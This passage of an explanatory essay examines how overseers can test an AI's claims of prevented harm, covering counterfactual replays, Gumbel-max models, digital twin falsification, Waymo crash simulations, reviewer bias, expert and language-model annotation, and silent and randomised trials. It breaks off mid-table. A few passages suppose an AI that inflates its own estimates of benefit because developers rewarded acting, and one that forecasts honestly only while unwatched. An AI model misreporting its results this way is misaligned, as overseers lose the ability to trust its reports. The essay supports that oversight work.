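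With five attempts per action, the margin of error on a single run's score can reach 60 points. To reduce it to 10 points, an overseer might need nearly 200 attempts per action. That is practical for a short office task, but much less so for an agent that works for days.

Even a thousand reruns would show only what tends to happen from that point. To find out what would have happened on the original occasion, the overseer also has to keep the chance events the same. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, try to do this for an AI that controls a mobile phone network. An operator types a request, and the AI configures a base station, then reports the speeds and delays that users experienced. They want to know what the AI would have reported if the operator had asked for something else.

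The AI's randomness is easy to reuse because the software generated the random numbers and can save them. The network's conditions are harder to reuse because nobody recorded exactly how each signal faded, so a neural network infers conditions that would explain the recorded speeds and delays. A simulator then runs the new configuration under those conditions, and the AI writes a new report.

Farzaneh and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of fresh run, which ignored the original occasion. In 100 test cases, the results were:

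| | Inferred conditions, in the simulator | Fresh run on the network | Fresh run in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Average error in delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with the true speeds | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with the true delays | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Report judged closest to the true one | 92% | 8% | 0% |

The method did better than trying the other request in a fresh run on the network itself, because that run has different random conditions from the original.

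However, the "network" was also a simulation, built with the same software as the simulator but with more realistic signals. Farzaneh and colleagues could therefore find the true answers by rerunning it with the same random seed, the number that fixes all of its random events. A real phone network has no seed, so the true answers can't be found this way. The method's errors also grew with a cruder simulator, so it could be considerably less accurate on a real network.

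Another version of the method produces several candidate reports, with a guarantee that at least one is usually close to the truth. The user chooses how often the guarantee may fail. Setting up the guarantee requires past cases with known counterfactual outcomes, which an overseer of a real network or hospital doesn't have.

### People don't reset

In Canale and Soulis's setup, customers never reply and agents work alone. In a real company, a customer who received too little might complain, and a colleague might notice the error and fix it. Leaving out these responses can make a mistake look more harmful than it would have been.

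A replay can reuse people's recorded replies only until the changed action would have led to a different reply. After that, someone has to invent the replies, perhaps with another language model, and the replay becomes a simulation. The agent may also change between the original run and the replay. Canale and Soulis point out that companies update the models they provide online, whereas anyone can keep a fixed copy of an openly available model.

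An overseer who receives a replay as evidence should therefore ask at which step it diverged from the original situation. The replay is strong evidence if the harm appears before the first simulated reply, but if the harm depends on how a simulated customer behaves over the following month, the overseer should treat it like any other prediction.

### A different treatment for the same patient

With patients, almost everything after the changed action comes from a model. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose a way to keep a patient's luck the same although nobody recorded it. In their model, every possible outcome j gets a score,

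score(j) = log P(j) + g(j)

and the outcome with the highest score happens. P(j) is the probability of that outcome under the chosen treatment, estimated from records. The noise, g(j), stands for everything else that affected the patient. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, which makes each outcome win exactly as often as its probability requires. To see what another treatment would have done, an analyst follows three steps:

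1. **Infer the noise.** Draw many random sets of g and keep only those in which the patient's actual outcome wins.
2. **Change the action.** Replace P with the probabilities under the other treatment.
3. **Rerun.** For each set of noise that was kept, see which outcome wins now.

Suppose 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, and an untreated patient has died. If the case is rerun with treatment, the patient lives in 60% of the reruns. A patient who had survived untreated would survive in every rerun with treatment. Whenever there are only two outcomes, the model has a built-in assumption that an action that raises survival harms nobody.

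That assumption would be right for Treatment 1 in Richens and colleagues' example but wrong for Treatment 2, which has the same survival rates but harms 10% of patients. If the ward AI used this model for a single decision, it would report no harm among any kind of patient whose average survival rises. Its estimate of harm would always be the lowest consistent with the data.

### Two models that fit the same data

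With more than two outcomes, models can disagree even more sharply. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four outcomes, which could be a patient's situation after a week:

| After a week | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary ward | 25% | 0% |
| In intensive care | 25% | 25% |
| Dead | 30% | 25% |
| At home | 20% | 50% |

Two models could each pick the outcome by drawing a number between 0 and 1. The first divides the scale in the order shown in the table. Without the drug, numbers from 0 to 0.25 mean an ordinary ward, 0.25 to 0.5 intensive care, 0.5 to 0.8 death, and the rest home. The second model puts home before death. Both models match every percentage in the table, so no trial could distinguish them.

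A patient who didn't get the drug and is still in intensive care must have a number between 0.25 and 0.5 in both models. With the drug, no numbers correspond to the ordinary ward, and intensive care covers 0 to 0.25. The next segment is death in the first model and home in the second. The first model therefore implies that the drug would have killed this patient, and the second implies that the patient would have gone home.

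Oberst and Sontag's model gives a third answer, that there is a 77% chance the patient would still be in intensive care and a 23% chance the patient would be at home. This answer depends on a sensible assumption, that a patient's outcome can change only to one that the drug makes relatively more likely. The model rules out death because the drug makes it less likely.

The method is more useful for finding mistakes, such as those in the evaluation of the sepsis policy that did poorly in Oberst and Sontag's simulator. They trained the policy on the records of 1,000 simulated patients, but hid the patients' blood sugar and diabetes status. Weighted importance sampling made the policy look better than the doctors' policy, and the Gumbel model's estimate was just as optimistic because the model was trained on the same incomplete records.

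But the model's predictions for individual patients also showed where the supposed gain came from. In 10% of cases, the model predicted that a patient who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low, yet the model predicted a quick discharge. A clinician with the full chart would see the problem immediately. An overseer could ask the ward AI for a similar list of the patients it estimates it saved, and have clinicians check those charts first.

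### Testing a simulator against real records

A digital twin is a simulator built to predict how a particular real process will respond to different actions. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) call a twin correct if it gives the right distribution of outcomes for every starting condition and every series of actions. A correct twin doesn't have to predict what happens to each individual, so it would still leave the fraction harmed uncertain, even if it were based on biology or engineering rather than learned from records.

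Records alone are never enough to certify that a digital twin is correct, because two twins that both fit the records could give different predictions of how untreated patients would have done with treatment. Certification therefore requires an extra assumption, usually that there is no hidden confounding.

Records can still prove a twin wrong. Clinicians treated 100 of the ward's 1,000 patients, and 80 of those survived. If clinicians had treated everyone, at least those 80 would have survived, and at most 980 would have, if all 900 untreated patients had also lived. The true survival rate under treatment is therefore between 8% and 98%, regardless of hidden factors. A twin that predicts 5% must be wrong, but the records can't rule out a prediction of 20% or 80%.

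The range is as wide as the share of patients who did not get the treatment. If clinicians had treated 900 of the 1,000 patients and 720 had survived, the range would be 72% to 82%. The test is therefore weakest for treatments that clinicians seldom give, which are the ones an overseer most needs to check when an AI departs from usual care.

Cornish and colleagues narrow the bounds for a series of treatments by also grouping patients by how their condition developed. A particular sequence of doses may be rare overall but common among patients whose blood pressure fell in the first hour. They prove that nobody can narrow these bounds further without adding assumptions.

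Pulse is an open-source simulator of human physiology whose developers had previously compared its output with the medical literature and expert opinion. Cornish and colleagues tested it against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They simulated the first four hours of care and checked 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood chemistry. To get bounds, they had to limit each measurement to the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles.

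They tested 1,442 hypotheses, each stating either that Pulse's average for a given measurement, treatment and patient group was not too high or that it was not too low. They limited the chance of any false rejection to 5%. Pulse failed at least one test on 10 of the 14 measurements. It failed 24 of 94 tests on blood chloride, which it consistently underestimated, and 21 of 94 on sodium, which it overestimated. Developers can use these results to see what to fix, and users can see which outputs to distrust. The four measurements with no failures may be accurate, or the tests may have been too weak to find the errors.

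Comparing a twin directly with the records can be misleading. Cornish and colleagues show two cases for blood bicarbonate, one where Pulse's output was close to the records and one where it was further away. The bounds ruled out the closer output but not the other. This can happen because the patients who got the treatment may be unusual. When an AI's developers say that their simulator reproduces past outcomes, the overseer should ask whether it has also passed a test of this kind on the outcome the claim depends on.

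### Reconstructed car crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, already uses simulations to support claims of prevented harm. Fatal crashes are so rare that showing a reduction in deaths from road data alone would take more than 10 billion miles of driving, according to estimates that Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, cite. The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, instead reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software:

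| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 100% | – | – |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The simulations cover only fatal crashes involving human drivers. They can therefore show deaths that Waymo's software would have prevented, but not deaths it would have caused on journeys that humans completed safely, so these figures don't measure how many lives it would save overall. Scanlon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of safety. They ran each simulation once and did not model the uncertainty in reconstructions based on police reports. They also compared the software with the drivers who crashed, and suggest an attentive human as a possible future baseline.

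There is better evidence for the average claim. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to a study by the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the roads and traffic were comparable, that is about 140 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, so an average for all cities is a poor guide to any one of them.

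Waymo has also made a counterfactual claim about a single crash. On January 23, 2026, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, according to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

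The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to the baseline in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*. He argues that a careful driver would have been more cautious before the child appeared, because it was school drop-off time and there were children and double-parked cars nearby. Waymo's model of an attentive human leaves this out. The company explains in *Collision avoidance effectiveness* that the simulated human drives as the software did until the conflict begins. The comparison therefore tests how quickly each driver reacts, but not whether a human would have been going more slowly. Koopman also told Axios, for *Robot vs. human* (2026), that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records.

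A rough calculation, assuming the girl appeared at the same distance from the car, shows how much the earlier speed matters. Over a fixed distance, the same braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, which reduced the square by 17² − 6² = 253. From 15 mph, where the square is 225, it would have stopped before reaching her. The human in Waymo's model slowed only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. Even with those slower reactions, a human who had been driving at 11 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph, no harder than the Waymo did.

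The car was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator. The road safety regulator is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school. Waymo's simulation can't be used to judge this, because it gives the human driver the same speed as the car.

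## Asking experts what would have happened

When nobody can rerun a case or reliably simulate it, an overseer can ask experts what would have happened. In medicine, experts can review a single case, such as a death, and judge whether different care would have changed the outcome. They can also estimate how hundreds of past patients would have done under treatments the patients never received, and an analyst can add those estimates to the records.

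### Judging whether a death was preventable

For *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors*, Hayward and Hofer (2001) had doctors review 111 deaths at seven American veterans' hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*, the reviewers thought optimal care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But many of these patients were close to death anyway. After allowing for that and for disagreement between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of those who died would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with optimal care.

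The reviewers disagreed widely. The average of two reviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.34, meaning that 34% of the variation in those averages came from real differences between cases. When preventable deaths are rare, unreliable reviewers will report too many of them. Suppose 10 deaths in 1,000 are preventable, and a reviewer correctly judges 95% of the preventable deaths and 95% of the others. The reviewer will flag 9 or 10 of the preventable deaths and about 50 of the others, and so report a rate of about 6% instead of the true 1%.

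Patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape objected in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2001) that the reviewers may have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things weren't as bad as people said. A ward's own clinicians could have a similar stake in how an AI's decisions look.

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four doctors rate each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital from 0 (not preventable) to 100. A single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.14, so by the standard formula an overseer would need about 25 reviewers per case to reach 0.8. A statistical model of the ratings put 8.4% of deaths in a "possibly preventable" group, but each reviewer had a 50% chance of rating a death in that group in the lowest quarter of the scale. The model assigned 31 individual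 patients to the group. For 5 of them, at least half of the reviewers thought the patient would probably have been alive three months later with error-free care.

Reviewers agree more about what happened than about what would have happened. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (2018) found good agreement on whether care had injured a patient, but only fair agreement on whether the injury was preventable.

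Asking experts for explicit probabilities doesn't necessarily help. RAND's *Appropriateness of Care* describes eight experts who estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke within a year, with and without surgery on a neck artery, for 45 kinds of patient. Only two of the eight gave estimates whose implied benefit clearly agreed with their own overall view of when surgery was appropriate. One reason was that the experts expected seriously ill patients to do badly with or without surgery. An overseer who asks clinicians whether an AI "saved" someone may therefore get a different answer from one who asks for the two probabilities and subtracts.

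### Knowing how the case ended

Reviewers of a death know that the patient died. Outcome bias is the effect of that knowledge on how they rate the care, and hindsight bias is its effect on how predictable they think the outcome was. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, measured both by sending 191 Dutch doctors the same case descriptions with randomly chosen endings. Two of the four cases gave these results:

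| Ending shown | Abdominal pain: care adequate | Abdominal pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome | Chest pain: care adequate | Chest pain: estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 88% | 20% | 24% | 38% |
| None | 84% | 15% | 8% | 49% |
| Bad | 44% | 32% | 5% | 62% |

A bad outcome roughly halved the share of doctors who called the care for abdominal pain adequate. A third case showed the same pattern, but the outcome made no difference in a headache case where the care had been excellent. Experienced doctors were also affected. A 1991 experiment had already found the effect in anaesthesia, where experts were about 30% more likely to call identical care substandard if the injury was severe, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011).

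The overseer should therefore give reviewers the patient's file as it stood when the AI acted and hide the outcome. When the claim is about one person, this withholds relevant evidence, because a death is evidence of how ill the patient was, and the harm formula uses it. Reviewers can record a blind estimate first, then see the outcome and record a second one.

Hiding the AI's argument from reviewers at first is also worthwhile. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI's suggested doses shifted what 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed, but adding a simple explanation of which measurements had mattered most did not shift their prescriptions further. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was did not predict whether it had influenced them. That experiment was about prescribing, and a written argument that a patient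 would otherwise have died might be more persuasive than a list of measurements. An overseer can test whether the argument sways reviewers by showing it to a random half of them and comparing the two halves' estimates.

### Adding experts' guesses to the records

Clinicians on the hospital ward treated 100 of 1,000 patients. To evaluate an AI that would treat everyone, an analyst could ask experts how each of the other 900 would have done with treatment. Researchers call each expert's guess a counterfactual annotation.

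*Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) shows that adding experts' guesses to the records as if they were extra patients gives wrong answers even when every guess is right. Suppose half of patients would live and half would die, with or without treatment. The records contain one of each, both untreated. An expert correctly says that the survivor would also have lived with treatment, and gives no opinion on the other patient. If the analyst enters this as a third patient, two of the three records show a survivor. Importance sampling then estimates survival at two thirds, although it is one half under any policy.

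Their solution is to give each real patient a total weight of 1 and divide it between the actual outcome and the guesses about that patient. If experts annotate every untaken action and the weights are equal, the estimate becomes

V = (1/n) × Σ [ π(aᵢ) yᵢ + Σ π(a) gᵢ(a) ]

where yᵢ is patient i's outcome under the action taken, aᵢ, and gᵢ(a) is the expert's guess for another action a. The inner sum covers all the other actions, and π is the new policy's probability of choosing each one. For an AI that treats everyone, this means using the real outcomes of the 100 treated patients and the guesses for the other 900. If the guesses are 5 points too high on average, at 85% instead of 80%, the estimate is (80 + 765) / 1,000 = 84.5%. The error is larger than the three-point gain the AI claims.

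A series of decisions is harder to annotate. The expert has to imagine the patient receiving a different treatment now and the AI's choices from then on, but a clinician will more naturally imagine usual care continuing. Tang and Wiens tested both kinds of guess on simulated sepsis patients, with outcomes scored from −1 to 1:

| Method | Typical error | Effective sample size (of 1,000) | Policies correctly judged better or worse than current care |
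|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.113 | 77 | 77% |
| Perfect guesses, added as extra patients | 0.128 | 207 | 50% |
| Perfect guesses, reweighted | 0.013 | 994 | 96% |
| Guesses that assume usual care continues, reweighted | 0.070 | 994 | 87% |
| The same guesses after a statistical correction | 0.028 | 994 | 90% |

The effective sample size is 994 in all three reweighted versions, although their errors differ by a factor of five. It counts guesses as observations, so an overseer can't use it to judge how good the guesses are. Tang and Wiens generated the guesses from the simulator, so their test shows that the arithmetic works, but not how accurately clinicians would guess.

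### Where imperfect guesses should go

*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that experts make mistakes. It uses a doubly robust estimator, which combines an outcome model with a correction, and experts' guesses can go into either or both. The paper proves that guesses with a consistent error bias the result if they are used in the correction, but not if they are used only in the model.

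In the ward example, an outcome model fitted to the 100 real outcomes and the 900 inflated guesses predicts 84.5% survival with treatment, but only 80 of the 100 treated patients survived. If the analyst uses the guesses only to fit the model, the correction removes the extra 4.5 points. If the analyst also uses them in the correction, the model is compared with the same guesses that biased it, so most of the model's error seems to disappear and the estimate stays at 84.5%.

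Mandyam and colleagues tested all three versions on simulated step counts from a fitness app and on simulated sepsis patients. Consistent errors in the guesses reduced accuracy much more than random ones did. The version that used guesses only in the model was at least as accurate as the best alternative, even when they deliberately gave it a poor outcome model.

They then used real American hospital records to evaluate potassium doses. They estimated how well the dosing policy for patients with kidney disease would work, using data from patients without it. With 100 guesses, the model-only version had the smallest error of the methods they compared. Further guesses helped for a while and then made little difference. The test is not exact, because the "true" value came from patients with kidney disease, who may respond differently to the same dose.

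The method is safest where the records already contain an answer, because this protection depends on overlap and on knowing how likely clinicians were to choose each action. If clinicians on the ward had picked the strongest patients for treatment, the correction would pull even accurate guesses towards the result for strong patients. If the AI has treated everyone for a year, there are no untreated patients to correct guesses about usual care. The protection also limits what guesses can add. On the ward, better guesses don't reduce the margin of error of about 8 points unless they help the model tell patients apart, because the whole correction comes from the 100 treated patients.

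More guesses can also make the outcome model worse. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) works out when to stop asking for them. Suppose the ward's experts answer only "lives" or "dies" and are 5 points too optimistic overall. The model's typical error is 4 points with no guesses, about 3.7 with 47, and 4.7 with all 900, because the experts' shared optimism eventually outweighs the real outcomes.

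### Language models as the experts

Clinicians' time is expensive, so researchers have tried language models as annotators. The potassium guesses in the *CANDOR* experiment came from OpenAI's o1. The paper describes them as largely in line with real measurements but gives no accuracy figure.

*APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model read a summary of a patient's condition and predicted the patient's potassium or sodium level after a dose. The researchers checked whether the prediction fell in the right category, such as below, within or above the normal range. The models' F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false classifications, were 0.79 to 0.89 for potassium and 0.74 to 0.81 for sodium.

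These scores cover only doses that patients received, because no one can check predictions for other doses. They are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If most patients end up in the normal range, a model that always predicts "normal" will score well too. Newer models may be more accurate, but blood potassium after a measured dose is unusually predictable, unlike survival.

The guesses helped most when the records had little data on the treatment being evaluated. When the researchers used patients on low doses to evaluate a high-dose policy, guesses reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. They made little difference when the patients had received doses similar to the policy's.

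### When the annotator is the AI under review

In the year when the ward AI treated everyone, 80% survived, and the AI put survival under usual care at 77%. Suppose an analyst with no records of untreated patients asks the same AI to guess how each patient would have done without treatment. Its guesses average 76.7%. Usual care treats one patient in ten, so the reweighted estimate is

0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 76.7% = 77%

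This matches the AI's claim exactly because the analyst has only collected the AI's opinion 1,000 times. Using 1,000 patients makes it look precise, but if the AI exaggerates because its developers rewarded it for acting, the guesses will contain the same exaggeration.

A closely related model, such as another from the same company, is little better if it learned from much the same data. Ten annotators whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Xiang and colleagues show that combining two sources gives a smaller consistent error than either source alone only if the two err in opposite directions. In *APRIL*, averaging the potassium guesses of o1 and o3-mini, both from OpenAI, was less accurate than using o1 alone. Neither paper measured how much related models share mistakes, so this evidence is indirect.

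The overseer can still use the AI's guesses in the outcome model where real outcomes are available to correct them. For the missing baseline, it is better to ask clinicians from hospitals that don't use the AI, without showing them the AI's estimate. The overseer should first test these clinicians on patients whose outcomes are known but hidden from them. A test on 100 patients could miss an average error of several points, and measuring that error to within three points would take almost 700 patients. Even if the clinicians predict well for patients a hospital chose to leave untreated, they may be wrong about those it chose to treat.

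## Silent trials and randomised trials of AI advice

Clinicians' guesses, records and simulators all substitute for outcomes that nobody observed. A hospital can observe some of those outcomes by testing the AI on new patients. In September 2026, Zhao published a six-rung ladder of evidence for AI in healthcare, with such tests near the top. Each rung depends on the ones below it.

| Rung | What a hospital does | What this can reveal about actions not taken |
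|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Agrees on the decision, the options and the outcome | Nothing yet, but it settles which alternative is the baseline |
| Identification | Checks the records for gaps and hidden confounding | Whether the records include enough cases of the alternative |
| Estimation | Estimates the policy's value from records | The average outcome, if the assumptions hold |
| Stress testing | Varies the assumptions, patients and outcome scores | How far that average could move |
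| Prospective study | Runs silent trials, then randomised ones | A randomised trial measures the average outcome under both options |
| Lifecycle | Monitors the AI after launch | Very little, unless some patients still get the baseline |

Zhao finds that most research on learned treatment policies uses old records. The AI Clinician's estimated gains, for example, came from the third rung. Zhao wants every study to name the highest rung it reached, and an overseer can ask an AI that claims to have prevented harm to do the same.

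### Why an accurate tool can do harm

Hospitals often judge a prediction tool by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a tool that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model can have a high AUC without benefiting patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, but their tumours respond best to radiation, so the centre withdraws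 radiotherapy from the patients whom it was helping.

Suppose half of the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy raises their survival from 20% to 40% but does nothing for the rest:

| | Fast-growing: survive | Slow-growing: survive | Everyone: survive | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, all treated | 40% | 60% | 50% | 0.60 |
| After, only slow-growing treated | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.71 |

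Using the model now kills one patient in ten, and the model looks more accurate than before because the patients it marked as likely to die are dying more often.

The opposite can happen when doctors give extra treatment to the patients a model marks as high-risk. If the treatment works, those patients' outcomes move closer to everyone else's, and the AUC falls. A hospital that watched only the AUC might withdraw a tool that was saving lives.

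Another common check is whether the model is calibrated, for example whether 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, this check would show that something had changed, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the doctors either haven't changed treatment or have changed it only for patients on whom it has no effect. Their proofs cover a simple setting with two kinds of patient and a past policy that treated everyone or no one.

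The same ambiguity affects claims of prevented harm. Suppose the ward AI forecasts 23 deaths per 100 patients under usual care, then takes over, and 20 per 100 die. This could mean that the AI saved three lives per 100 patients or that its forecast was three deaths too high.

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, offer a way to check forecasts of what would happen if everyone followed one course of treatment. They cite a review of 13 studies that made such forecasts, none of which had tested how accurate they were. Their method has two steps:

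1. Follow each patient only for as long as their care matches the course in question. To check a forecast for patients who never get a drug, stop counting a patient on the day they start it.
2. Give more weight to similar patients who remain. If a quarter of patients with a certain condition start the drug on day three, each of the others counts as 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 patients from then on.

Leaving out the second step can make a bad forecast look good. In the version of the ward example with two age groups, a forecast that 80% would survive if everyone were treated matches the raw records, but weighting for age gives 69%. The method still assumes no hidden confounding.

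### The Epic sepsis model

An accuracy figure can depend heavily on when the prediction was made. One example comes from Epic Systems, an American maker of health-record software, which released a model in 2018 that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers tested the model on 27,697 patients and found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). The model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review.

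Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model told doctors anything they did not already know. Using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, they counted predictions up to three different points:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 79% |
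| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Until doctors showed signs of suspecting it | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test, and in 85% of sepsis cases they came before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly predicting sepsis from a doctor's decision to treat it. Any model would do somewhat worse early in a stay, when it has less data. But an AUC of 0.47 means the scores were no better than guesses before doctors acted.

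A developer might count every flagged patient who survived as someone the alert saved, even though doctors had begun treating many of them before the alert appeared. The overseer should therefore ask when each alert appeared and when clinicians first acted.

Epic released a new version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

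This comparison may favour the new version. The study counted a visit as sepsis only if doctors had taken cultures and given antibiotics. The new version's alerts could prompt doctors to do both, while the old version ran silently. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the measured accuracy. They also note that sepsis rates did not change when the new version was introduced, and that the old version had sent alerts before then. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study was not designed to show whether the model reduces deaths.

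### What a silent trial can test

In a silent trial, the AI runs on live cases without showing its output to the people who decide. Such a trial is easiest to run before a hospital relies on the tool. Staff can find out whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts the AI would send and how often its advice would differ from usual care. They also record the AI's forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so its developers can't adjust them afterwards.

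Suppose the ward runs a silent trial on 1,000 patients, and the AI forecasts each patient's survival with and without the treatment. The AI would treat everyone, but clinicians treat only 100. The overseer can check the forecasts with treatment for those 100 patients and the forecasts without treatment for the other 900. Nobody can check the forecasts of how those 900 would have done with treatment, and the AI's claimed gain depends on them.

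A silent trial is therefore a good test of the baseline. About 760 patients would be enough to measure survival under usual care to within three percentage points. If the AI had estimated that survival rate at 77% and the trial found 80%, the claimed gain would disappear before the AI was used to treat anyone.

Once the AI treats everyone, the ward can observe survival with treatment but can no longer observe the baseline. Comparing the live period with the silent one gives a rough estimate of the gain, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies may change at the same time, and outcomes may be improving or worsening anyway. For example, an overseer would struggle to tell whether a three-point rise in survival came from the AI or from a milder winter.

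A silent trial can't show whether clinicians would ignore, misread or tire of the AI's alerts, because they never see them. Accurate forecasts in a silent trial also don't guarantee honest ones afterwards, because an AI whose developers reward it for acting has nothing to gain by exaggerating while nobody uses its output.

The hospital also needs to decide in advance what staff should do if they notice that the silent AI has flagged a patient as being in immediate danger. Staff can hardly ignore the flag, but a patient they help because of it is no longer receiving usual care, so the overseer should analyse those cases separately.

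### How many patients a randomised trial needs

To measure the ward AI's effect directly, the hospital could assign patients at random to the AI's policy or to usual care. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. For 80% against 77%,

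n = 7.84 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

The two arms together need about 5,900 patients. A ward that admits 1,000 such patients a year would take almost six years to enrol them, and by then the AI's developers would probably have replaced it. The trial would therefore need several hospitals to take part.

This calculation assumes that the AI's decisions take effect. If it only advises, and clinicians follow the advice in half the cases where they would have done something else, the gain might shrink to 1.5 points. Detecting that would take about 12,000 patients per arm, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed.

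Advice can also spread between the arms. A clinician who sees the AI recommend the treatment for one patient may start giving it to others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives some clinicians access to the model and others none, then compares their patients' outcomes. This requires more patients than randomising them individually, since those who share a clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per clinician and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

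When an AI mostly agrees with clinicians, a trial can enrol fewer patients by randomising only the disagreements. Suppose an AI disagrees with clinicians about one patient in ten, and its choice raises those patients' survival from 77% to 87%. Across all patients the gain is one percentage point, and detecting it would take about 27,000 patients per arm. If clinicians recorded their decisions first and the trial randomised only the cases where the AI disagreed, about 230 patients per arm would be enough. Finding those 460 patients would take roughly 4,600 admissions. This design tests the AI's choices but not how clinicians respond to its advice.

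### Randomising the advice in court

When the law or professional duty requires a person to make the decision, researchers can randomise whether that person sees the AI's advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release an arrested person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff gave the judge the scores and recommendation only when the case number was even.

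The interim results cover 1,891 cases:

| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
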